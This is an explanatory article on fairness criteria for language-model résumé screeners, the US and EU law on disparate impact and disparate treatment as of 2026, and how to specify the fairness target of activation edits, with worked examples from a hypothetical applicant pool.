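Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the wrong measure of fairness because it helps us decide what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how we act. How we should act also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Hellman describes a doctor who recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks an infection is very unlikely, but an untreated one would be fatal. Courts similarly require more proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment, because convicting an innocent person is worse than wrongly awarding damages.

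On this view, a fair system weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way for each group. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate. In the pool after the swapped-name edit, the ratio is 1.22 for group A (43.3% to 35.5%) and 0.54 for group B (26.9% to 50%). The employer seems to give applicants from group A, but not group B, the benefit of the doubt.

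The model treats identical work histories identically. Rearranging step 3 of the proof gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). When the employer interviews according to calibrated scores, y is the false-positive rate and 1 − x is the false-negative rate, so the ratio of false-positive to false-negative rates depends only on the base rate, p. Any calibrated model would therefore produce the same ratios, 1.22 and 0.54, however accurate its predictions.

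Hellman concedes that the ratio can mislead in this way. She treats a difference as a reason for suspicion rather than as unfairness in itself, so the employer has reason to check whether the outcome data are biased and whether the data, if accurate, reflect an earlier wrong. Her example is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against prisoners because abuse predicts reoffending. Even if the prediction is accurate, the board makes victims of one injustice suffer another, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. A screener might do the same if group B had more career gaps because previous employers had unfairly dismissed its members. This is a serious worry about the pool, but the difference in base rates is already a reason for it, and the error ratio adds no further evidence.

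### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel would replace the statistical criteria with a rule for decisions. The decision-maker estimates each person's probability of the outcome as accurately as possible, then applies the same threshold to everyone. The threshold depends on costs and benefits. If interviewing a suitable person is worth twice what an interview costs, the employer gains on average by interviewing anyone with more than a 50% chance of being suitable.

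This rule usually produces unequal error rates when the groups' probabilities have different distributions. Error rates count everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it whose treatment nobody would dispute. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that equalizing the rates typically means misclassifying people in both groups. For example, the balanced rule for the pool rejects about a third of the applicants from group A who have a 70% chance of being suitable, while interviewing some from group B who have a 20% chance. With 900 interviews, the employer could find at most about 550 suitable people under balanced error rates, but would find 630 if it interviewed only applicants with an unbroken history.

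In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel, with three more authors, extend the criticism. They conclude that formal fairness criteria typically lead to strongly Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that another policy is better by every relevant standard.

The case for a single threshold depends on whose gains and losses we count. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of decision-makers, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. An employer that misses one suitable applicant can often interview another, but the rejected applicant may lose months of income, which the employer's calculation leaves out. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for losses that differ between people, and accept that these could justify different thresholds for different groups. But once we include such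 losses, their framework no longer favors a single threshold, and the employer must again decide how much each group's losses should count.

### Whether measured differences are real

The arguments so far assume that the measured base rates are accurate. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits we want to judge, such as ability, from the data we observe, such as work history. They describe two worldviews, each of which calls for an approach that is wrong under the other. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect the traits accurately, and a fair system treats people with similar data similarly. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same underlying traits, and differences in the data come from structural bias. A system that relies on such data discriminates, so a fair system must treat the groups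 equally.

Under the second worldview, group B in the pool would be as suitable as group A, and its 35% would come from flawed records, for instance because supervisors underrate its members. The true base rates would then be equal, and the theorems would no longer force a choice. But a score calibrated to the records would underestimate group B, and testing the score against the same records would not reveal the error.

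The employer can't observe the true trait. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that this makes each worldview an assumption. Better measurement, such as a blind work trial, could provide some evidence, but it would seldom show which worldview is correct.

A difference can also be real and still unjust, as in Hellman's parole example. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) associates equal calibration with the view that differences in base rates have a morally benign cause, such as personal choice. It argues that the supposed conflict between individual and group fairness is really a conflict between such worldviews. An employer therefore has to decide whether its records are accurate and, if they are, whether it may hold them against applicants. More data could help with the first decision but not much with the second.

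### General-purpose models

Anthis and colleagues go further, arguing that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy even one nontrivial group criterion. Group criteria are defined for a particular population and decision, and a chatbot has neither. Their paper cites a proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations someone might apply it to.

Full erasure equalized interview rates in the original pool at 45% by giving B names a 20-point advantage. If a second employer used the same edited model on a pool where half of each group had unbroken work histories, it would interview 35% of group A and 55% of group B. The swapped-name edit would produce equal rates in this second pool, but only because the two groups' work histories are alike.

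Different uses also need different information. A lender may want to exclude gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Training text contains too many references to nationality, gender and dialect for a developer to remove them all without distorting it. Dwork and Ilvento showed that combining fair components doesn't necessarily produce a fair system. For example, an employer could pass candidates from an edited screener to a second model whose output still depends on names.

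Anthis and colleagues' argument is weaker for a résumé screener with one job description, a known applicant pool and recorded outcomes. They themselves recommend context-specific evaluations. They consider it infeasible with current methods, such as fine-tuning, to change how a model uses a trait for one task only. Activation edits come closer, because a developer can switch them on for résumé screening and leave them off elsewhere. Anthis and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not develop their analysis mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problems they describe. Their argument is therefore best read as a warning against calling any model, edited or not, fair without naming the use and the population.

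## Whether the law permits or requires such an edit

When an employer can't satisfy every notion of fairness at once, U.S. law partly determines which it may choose. An edit that stops names from affecting scores is probably lawful, but one that shifts scores by group until interview rates match probably isn't. It is less clear whether an employer may choose a neutral rule because of its effect on one group, and the Supreme Court has just agreed to hear a case on that question. Federal agencies have turned against disparate-impact law, which was the main legal reason for an employer to care about differences in interview rates between groups.

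### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The stated reason is that such liability all but forces businesses to consider race and balance their results by race. The order directed every agency to give low priority to enforcing statutes that include disparate-impact liability, and listed Title VII's hiring provisions among them. It also gave the Attorney General and the chair of the EEOC 45 days to reassess pending cases that rely on this theory of liability.

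*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the EEOC's long-standing reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. The Office, which advises the executive branch, would keep disparate impact only as a tool for detecting likely intentional discrimination and would limit claims in three ways.

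1. The employer need only show that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively related to the job.
2. The plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
3. The plaintiff must also prove that an alternative would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account.

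Under these limits, the employer in the example pool could keep its preference for an unbroken work history despite an adverse-impact ratio of 0.64. The preference is obviously related to the job. Halving the weight on work history would leave the employer with fewer suitable interviewees, so that alternative wouldn't serve the employer equally well. If a plaintiff suggested asking applicants about their career gaps, the employer could answer that reading the explanations takes time, and in the Office's view a reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness is enough to defeat the claim.

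The opinion fits poorly with *Griggs*. The Office lists high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests among the practices that are presumptively job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down two very similar requirements in that case. The Office explains *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, noting that Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it.

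Other parts of the opinion have more support. The Supreme Court had already required proof that a specific practice caused the disparity, and Congress kept that requirement in 1991. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. A court could therefore accept some of the Office's limits without accepting its view that disparate impact is only evidence of intent. The Office supports that view with a lone concurrence by Justice Scalia and with *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about a different statute, the Voting Rights Act.

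The EEOC's 1978 selection guidelines were still in force when the Office wrote, but Law360 reported that the agency has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that the EEOC's published agenda lists the agency's plans and doesn't change existing law. The agency has moved faster on narrower guidance, voting in October to withdraw its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

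The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has also announced that it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination where the law allows. It made the announcement in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* dates the announcement to August 7 and adds that the agency loosened or otherwise modified the terms of three earlier settlements.

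The FTC also criticized the measurements used to support such claims, calling the four-fifths rule a suspect method and objecting to inferring people's race from their surnames and addresses. An employer or lender without records of applicants' race has few other ways to estimate its selection rates by group.

### Loans and other credit

The change in credit law goes further, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has rewritten a binding regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" modeled on *Griggs*. The new version, which took effect on July 21, 2026, states that the Act provides no such test.

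In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the CFPB says the amendments clarify what the statute requires. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that regulators of both parties had read the statute the other way for 50 years, and that Congress amended it repeatedly without objecting to that reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court to strike down the rule, but not to suspend it in the meantime. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation.

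The new commentary keeps an exception for neutral criteria that work as proxies, provided that the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait. This would cover proxy discrimination in its oldest sense, such as a lender scoring postcodes in order to avoid Black borrowers. It probably wouldn't cover a language model that had learned to mark down a social club, unless the lender knew about the penalty and kept it with that intention.

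Mortgages are still subject to a disparate-impact test because the Supreme Court recognized such claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC notes that borrowers could still sue under the statute. The same model could therefore face a disparate-impact test when it scores a home loan but not, under the CFPB's reading of federal law, when it scores a car loan.

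### Private lawsuits and state law

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal it. Neither can the Justice Department's opinion, which leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. An employer that relied on the opinion could still lose in court. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

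The best-known private suit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. The judge reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen applicants. In 2025, she allowed his age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

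Both rulings were preliminary, and neither established that the software discriminates. But they suggest that a company that sells an edited screener could itself have to defend the screener's effects. The age claim also shows a limit of the Justice Department's argument, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination aside. Age comes under a separate statute, and the Constitution gives it less protection than race.

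Several states have strengthened their own rules. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's ban on employment discrimination, including its rules on disparate impact, to automated decision systems. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defense. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated hiring tools. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one.

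In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI that would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026, while they debated changes to its requirements. Descriptions of the 2024 text may therefore not match the current statute, which is the one that matters for anyone who builds or uses a screener in Colorado.

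Lenders also face rules that differ by state. A source quoted in American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts that the states will "fill in the gaps", and says that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey recognize disparate impact in lending, housing and employment. NCLC adds that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders of their duties under state law, and that Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026.

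It is uncertain whether these state laws will survive. The executive order in the Federal Register directed the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override them. The FTC acknowledged that its statement does not override state law, but warned that obeying state law won't necessarily protect a company from federal enforcement. A lender could therefore adjust its model to satisfy New Jersey's rules and then have to defend the adjustment against a federal claim of intentional discrimination.

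### European law

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Under European law, an employer can discriminate directly without intending to. If it bought a screener that lowers the scores of applicants with B names, it would struggle to defend itself by saying it didn't know. American law is less certain here, because disparate treatment requires intent. The European standard for indirect discrimination is also stricter than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes, under which a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful". A European employer that prefers unbroken work histories would have to justify that preference by showing that it couldn't reasonably achieve its aim in a less harmful way.

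European law allows some positive action, within limits set by the Court of Justice. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a rule that preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented, as long as the employer considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that gave a post to a less qualified candidate because of sex. An edit that automatically adds 20 points to the score of every candidate with a B name would probably fail for the same reason.

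The EU's AI Act addresses what sensitive data a developer may use for an edit. It classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. European data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the Act lets the provider of a high-risk system process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterward.

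A developer who computes an edit by swapping invented names needs no such permission, because the names belong to nobody. This method would also make it harder to argue that an edit for the same purpose requires knowing the ethnicity of real applicants. Measuring selection rates does require data on real applicants, because invented ones can't show how an employer's real applicants fare. Sex is not one of the specially restricted categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to it.

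The Act's rules for high-risk hiring systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. It also proposed extending the permission to more systems and to the companies that use those systems. The permission covers only data, so an employer that uses it to build an edit must still comply with the law on direct and indirect discrimination.

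### Whether using race to build an edit is disparate treatment

Developers use race or sex to compute all of these edits, even if only to decide which names to swap. An applicant who loses an interview after an edit might claim that this use of race or sex is disparate treatment. Three parts of American law are relevant to that claim.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which White candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer can lawfully take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a statistical disparity alone doesn't provide one.

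New Haven had thrown out every candidate's test results. Changing a candidate's race would not have preserved a passing score, so a swap test would have found no gap. The Court looked instead at the city's reason for discarding the results, which was the race of the candidates who had passed. An edit that leaves no swap gap could therefore still be disparate treatment if the employer adopted it for a similar reason. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

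Title VII also bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race or sex. Congress added this ban in 1991 to stop race norming, in which the federal employment service ranked people's aptitude scores against those of their own racial group. Whether a language model's résumé score is such a test is less certain, since the applicant doesn't answer any questions.

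In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against two universities that gave some applicants credit for their race. It reasoned that an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others because places are limited. The ruling concerns the Constitution and Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. It doesn't directly govern private hiring, but Justice Gorsuch's concurrence connected the wording of Title VI with that of Title VII, which covers employment. The Court still allowed universities to consider an essay about how race had affected an applicant's life, if they gave credit for a quality such as courage. An edit that suppresses race in a model's activations might also suppress this legitimate credit.

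### Removing the influence of a name

The swapped-name edit lowers scores for A names and raises them for B names, which moves about 50 interviews from group A to group B. An A applicant who is not interviewed could argue that the employer used race to alter the scores. The edit also has the form that the 1991 ban describes, because whether a score rises or falls depends on the name.

The claim would probably fail, because the applicant's race no longer affects the result. The same applicant would now get the same score with a B name. The applicant lost an advantage that came from the name, and Title VII gives nobody a right to that advantage. The employer's reason also differs from New Haven's. The city acted because the exam results differed by race, and it had not found that the exam treated anyone differently. Here the employer acts on a swap gap, which is evidence of different treatment.

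Kim (2022) supports this conclusion in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. She argues that the law doesn't forbid every use of race in building a model, and that many ways of removing bias don't favor anyone. A developer could build a model in many ways, and an applicant has no claim to the version that would have favored them. This argument is strongest before the employer has scored anyone. If the employer edits the model after seeing who would get interviews, and then scores the same people again, its conduct looks more like New Haven's.

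The employer's consistency is also evidence of its intent. In many recent models, the swap gap favors Black and female candidates, so removing it would get them fewer interviews. Removing gaps in both directions is good evidence that an employer objects to the influence of names. The employer would have a harder time denying that it meant to change the racial balance if it removed only the gaps that hurt a group it wants to hire.

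Using the same formula for every applicant is a weaker defense than it looks, because the formula can still favor one group. Affine concept editing applies one equation to every résumé and never looks up an applicant's group. LEACE also applies one equation to everyone, but in the pool it gives B names a 20-point advantage. A developer could truthfully tell a court that either method treats every résumé with the same formula, so the court would also need to know how changing the name affects the scores.

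No federal statute specifically requires an employer to edit a model. But an employer risks a disparate-treatment claim if it keeps using a screener after learning that it lowers scores for B names. The employer could edit the model, hide the names, or stop using the screener. It couldn't defend the gap by arguing that the unedited model finds slightly more suitable people, because under Title VII business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination.

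### Matching interview rates

Full linear erasure equalizes the interview rates, but any A applicant would score 20 points higher with a B name, which is disparate treatment under the but-for test. The edit also comes close to race norming, because the edited model in effect scores each work history relative to the applicant's own group.

Under *Ricci*, the employer has a defense only if it has strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case if it kept the model with only the effect of names removed. A ratio of 0.64 isn't enough, because work history predicts suitability in the pool and the employer could probably justify using it. If work history turned out not to predict suitability, the employer would have that evidence, but it could then stop using work history, which requires no adjustment by group.

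A second defense is voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed a public employer to consider sex in a promotion. EEOC guidelines used to protect employers that adopted such plans in good faith, but Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that this protection ended on July 6, 2026. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the rescission doesn't reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, suggests that later decisions have fatally weakened both.

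Legal scholars were already divided before *SFFA*. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, concludes that Title VII and the Constitution permit some algorithmic affirmative action, and that it should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores. One reason is that a model trained or edited before use has no earlier result to alter. This helps with the wording of the ban, but it doesn't rebut the claim of an applicant who shows that a different name would have led to an interview.

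Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic, warning that courts would treat many fairness methods as affirmative action. They note that the university cases rejected fixed numerical weights for race. They find a better precedent in cases on government contracts, which let a public body use explicit racial remedies for its own past discrimination if the remedies match its share of responsibility. In the pool, the employer's model rejected about 100 B applicants because of their names, so a remedy for those people might be defensible. The remaining 20-point difference in interview rates comes from work histories, and the pool contains no evidence that this employer caused it.

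In her article on error ratios, Hellman also argues that using race in an algorithm to decide how to treat other information isn't necessarily disparate treatment. Her argument has moral force when career gaps mean different things in each group, because ignoring the group then denies B applicants interviews they deserve. It is less convincing as a prediction of what courts would do under Title VII, since accuracy was no defense in *Manhart*, the pension case.

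The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. Under the CFPB's new rule, however, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who can participate in their programs. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew a 2022 statement on such programs, according to Orrick's *Agencies jointly rescind 2022 interagency statement on special purpose credit programs* (2026). This exception would therefore give little protection to a bank that used an edit to equalize approval rates by race.

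### Neutral rules chosen for their racial effect

The employer could halve the weight on work history instead of adding points for B names. This would barely satisfy the four-fifths rule, with no swap gap. If the employer chose this weight to reach the four-fifths ratio, it adopted a neutral rule because of its effect on the groups.

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about this kind of choice in admissions to selective public-school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. The challengers argue that the county adopted race-neutral criteria to change the programs' racial makeup, at the expense of Asian American students.

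The federal appeals court that covers Maryland had already considered a similar dispute in Virginia, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). A selective high school had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each middle school. The share of offers that went to Asian American students fell sharply, but they still received offers at a higher rate than applicants overall. The court upheld the policy, partly because it saw no adverse effect on a group that still did better than average. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024, over a dissent by Justice Alito.

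The Justice Department sides with the challengers on the general question. Its Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group that loses share. The office cites Justice Alito's dissent, which is not binding law. A ruling in the Montgomery County case could adopt that position as a holding or reject it.

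The Supreme Court could also settle how to measure the harm. When the employer halves the weight on work history, group A's interview rate falls from 55% to 50%. Group A gets 50 fewer interviews than under the previous model, but by the Virginia court's measure it has suffered no adverse effect, because its rate is still above group B's 40%. If the Supreme Court measures harm against the previous model, almost any change meant to narrow a gap would harm someone in the legal sense.

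A ruling on public schools would interpret the Constitution, which doesn't bind private employers directly. The ruling could still affect them, because courts might define intentional discrimination the same way under Title VII. The statute's ban on intentional discrimination would then conflict with its disparate-impact rule, which requires an employer to adopt an equally good practice with less adverse effect. An employer that did so would usually be choosing the practice for its effect on a group. The Court could avoid this conflict by distinguishing between removing an unjustified barrier and pursuing a racial target.

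The evidence about work history would then matter a great deal. If the employer tested its records and found that career gaps predict performance only half as well as it had assumed, it would have a reason to halve the weight on them, regardless of which group gained. If its estimates had not changed, its only apparent reason for halving the weight would be the ratio.

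## How to specify the fairness target of an edit

If an employer's reason for changing a model can decide whether the change is lawful, the employer should write the reason down first. A fairness target is a written statement of which quantity an edit should equalize, for whom, to what value and within what tolerance. "Remove racial bias from the screener" is not specific enough, because a developer could say it of almost every edit to the example pool. A usable target has six entries:

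1. the decision that the model informs, and the legal duty that applies to it
2. the quantity to equalize, and the people to compare
3. the contrast set that defines the edit
4. the value to which the edit moves the trait's component
5. the tolerance, and the population on which to test it
6. the notions of fairness that the edit knowingly leaves unmet

The first entry limits the others, since the law rules out some quantities for some decisions. The first entry also determines where the edit should be active. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *MidSteer* that a developer can build edits of this type into a model's weights, so that they add no computation when the model runs. But the edit would then also apply to every other use of the model. The last entry is necessary because, by the impossibility theorems, some notion of fairness will go unmet when base rates differ, and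 applicants should be able to find out which.

### The quantity and the people to compare

Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, offer a compact way to write the second entry. They call a model stratified-invariant if a trait doesn't affect the distribution of its predictions among people who share some characteristic S:

P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s)

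Ŷ(z) is the prediction the model would make for a person if the trait had the value z. The equation must hold for all trait values z and z′, every prediction y and every value s.

The choice of S determines the notion of fairness. If S contains everything else that influences the prediction, we compare a person with the same person with a different trait, which is the strictest individual standard. With a coarser S, an auditor can often check the condition using ordinary records. If group membership is as good as random among people with the same S, and every group is present among them, the condition holds exactly when their predictions have the same distribution in each group. This is demographic parity if S is empty and equalized odds if S is the true outcome.

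The table applies the same comparison to the pool after the swapped-name edit.

| What the compared applicants share (S) | Interview rate, group A | Interview rate, group B | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Suitability for the job | 64.5% if suitable, 43.3% if not | 50.0% if suitable, 26.9% if not | 16.4 points |
| Work history | 70% if unbroken, 20% if not | 70% if unbroken, 20% if not | 0 |

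An employer that chooses work history can report a gap of zero. But it has assumed that work history is a fair basis for comparing people, and it needs evidence for that assumption.

Cotta and Maddison chose S separately for each task. For biographies of nurses and surgeons, they compared people with the same occupation. For clinical notes, they compared employed and unemployed patients with the same history of alcohol abuse. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether to raise someone's credit line, they followed Tamkin and colleagues and left S empty.

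They also developed a prompting method that works on closed models. The model rewrites the text to obscure the trait, adds a randomly chosen value of the trait and makes its prediction. It usually does this three times and takes the majority answer. On three models that are now old, this reduced the gap in 23 of 27 combinations of model and task, compared with 14 for the best ordinary instruction. When the true S wasn't available, the model had to guess it.

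The second entry should also specify the level at which to average. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) describe a hiring model that prefers men both as doctors and as nurses. The first preference fits a stereotype and the second contradicts it, so the two could cancel out in an overall stereotype score. They found a similar pattern when Gemma-3 12B had to identify the person in a picture who had a given occupation. Adding a steering vector reduced the overall stereotype gap from 18.3 to 8.2 points but raised the average gap within each occupation from 26.5 to 30.9. An employer that recruits for several jobs should therefore set the target for each job.

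### Which pairs should get the same answer

A contrast set of swapped names is appropriate only if both prompts in a pair deserve the same answer. This is almost always true for résumés, but a model with broader uses will also get questions whose answers depend on the trait the names signal. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat ignoring group differences as the ideal.

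In one set of 16,000 questions, half call for a distinction between groups. One of these describes a clothing store that bans headwear and asks which item the store might forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The law requires reasonable accommodation of religious practice, so the correct answer is the baseball cap.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. DiffAware is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly. CtxtAware is the number of these correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of distinctions the model draws where none is justified. Suppose a model draws the right distinction in 800 of 1,000 cases that call for one, and an unjustified distinction in 200 of 1,000 cases that call for equal treatment. It scores 0.80 on both. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on DiffAware.

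Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on standard fairness benchmarks, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. In three of the larger models, instructions against bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. A model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be unbiased. Instructions to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. They didn't test edits to activations, but fixing a model's gender component could plausibly cause the same kind of mistake.

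Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a model to give equally good answers only where race or gender should not matter. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). A language model then sorted the pairs using a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

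| Label | Pairs | Desired answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | The same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or White user |
| Dependent | 379 | Different, because the trait changes what is correct | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

One reason to label a pair "dependent" is that the trait changes a health or risk assessment, but only 87 of the 1,144 pairs from a health dataset got this label.

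Demir and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, using a second model, the reward model, to score each reply. Standard training of this type increased the differences between groups, likely in part because the reward model's scores depended on the cue. It scored an identical reply higher under the White version of a prompt 69% of the time, and under the male version 74% of the time.

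Their most successful method compares the quality of the replies instead of their wording. It takes the replies to one version of the prompt, rewrites them to refer to the other group, and scores them as replies to the other version, alongside that version's own replies. Training then reduces any difference between the two average scores. When the training data also included dependent pairs, they applied this correction only to the invariant ones. Three language models acting as judges rated the replies to invariant pairs as more even-handed than after standard training, and the quality of replies to dependent pairs was maintained.

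The results were worse on the tests that most resemble hiring. On yes-or-no decisions, the difference between groups was as large as after standard training. The model also answered fewer questions correctly when they called for a distinction. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are contestable normative claims. They plan to release the pairs but not their scoring rubrics.

An employer can sort its own pairs in the same way. Two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name are an invariant pair. A pair is dependent if one applicant asks to move an interview because of a religious holiday, since the employer may owe that applicant an accommodation.

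### The value of the trait's component

The contrast set gives the developer a direction, but not the value to which the edit should move each applicant's component. A swap test can't determine that value, because any fixed value passes. In the pool, the component averages 9 for A names and 7 for B names. The table shows what happens if the developer sets everyone's component to the A center (9), the midpoint (8) or the B center (7).

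| Value | Score with and without an unbroken history | Rate, group A | Rate, group B | Overall rate | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (A center) | 0.75, 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 8 (midpoint) | 0.70, 0.20 | 55% | 35% | 45% | 0 |
| 7 (B center) | 0.65, 0.15 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0 |

Only the midpoint is calibrated here. The A center raises every B applicant's score by 10 points and leaves A applicants' scores unchanged, but the employer must hold 100 more interviews than with the unedited model. The B center lowers every A applicant's score by 10 points without changing B applicants' scores, so an employer could eliminate the swap gap without helping anyone the model had disadvantaged.

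The value doesn't matter if the employer ranks applicants and interviews the top 900, because the same change to every score doesn't alter their order. It matters a lot if the employer uses a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.68, the employer selects all 1,000 applicants with an unbroken history under either the A center or the midpoint, but selects nobody under the B center.

The midpoint is calibrated in this pool only because the unedited model adds as much for an A name as it subtracts for a B name. If the model had scored group A correctly and group B too low, the A center would have been calibrated instead. An employer needs data on how people perform to find out which is the case.

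Another candidate is the value that changes the activations least. If the edit sets everyone's component to b, the average squared change is

average of (v·u − b)² = variance of v·u + (average of v·u − b)²

This is smallest when b is the average over all applicants. LEACE keeps the overall mean unchanged for the same reason. In the earlier variant of the pool, where group A makes up 80% of applicants, the average is 8.6 and the midpoint is 8. Using the average would give scores of 0.73 and 0.23. The employer would interview as many people as before the edit, but every score would be 0.03 too high.

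Gaintseva and colleagues prove that setting a component to zero changes the activations least if they have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions. Real activations usually don't meet these conditions, which may help explain why zeroing disabled the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suspect that those models' unusually large activations played a part.

The fourth entry should also give the strength of the edit. Moving the component halfway to the midpoint leaves a swap gap of 5 points in the pool. Moving it twice the distance to the midpoint reverses the gap, to 10 points in favor of B names. Gaintseva and colleagues use this doubled correction to replace one concept with another.

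### Tolerance and the test population

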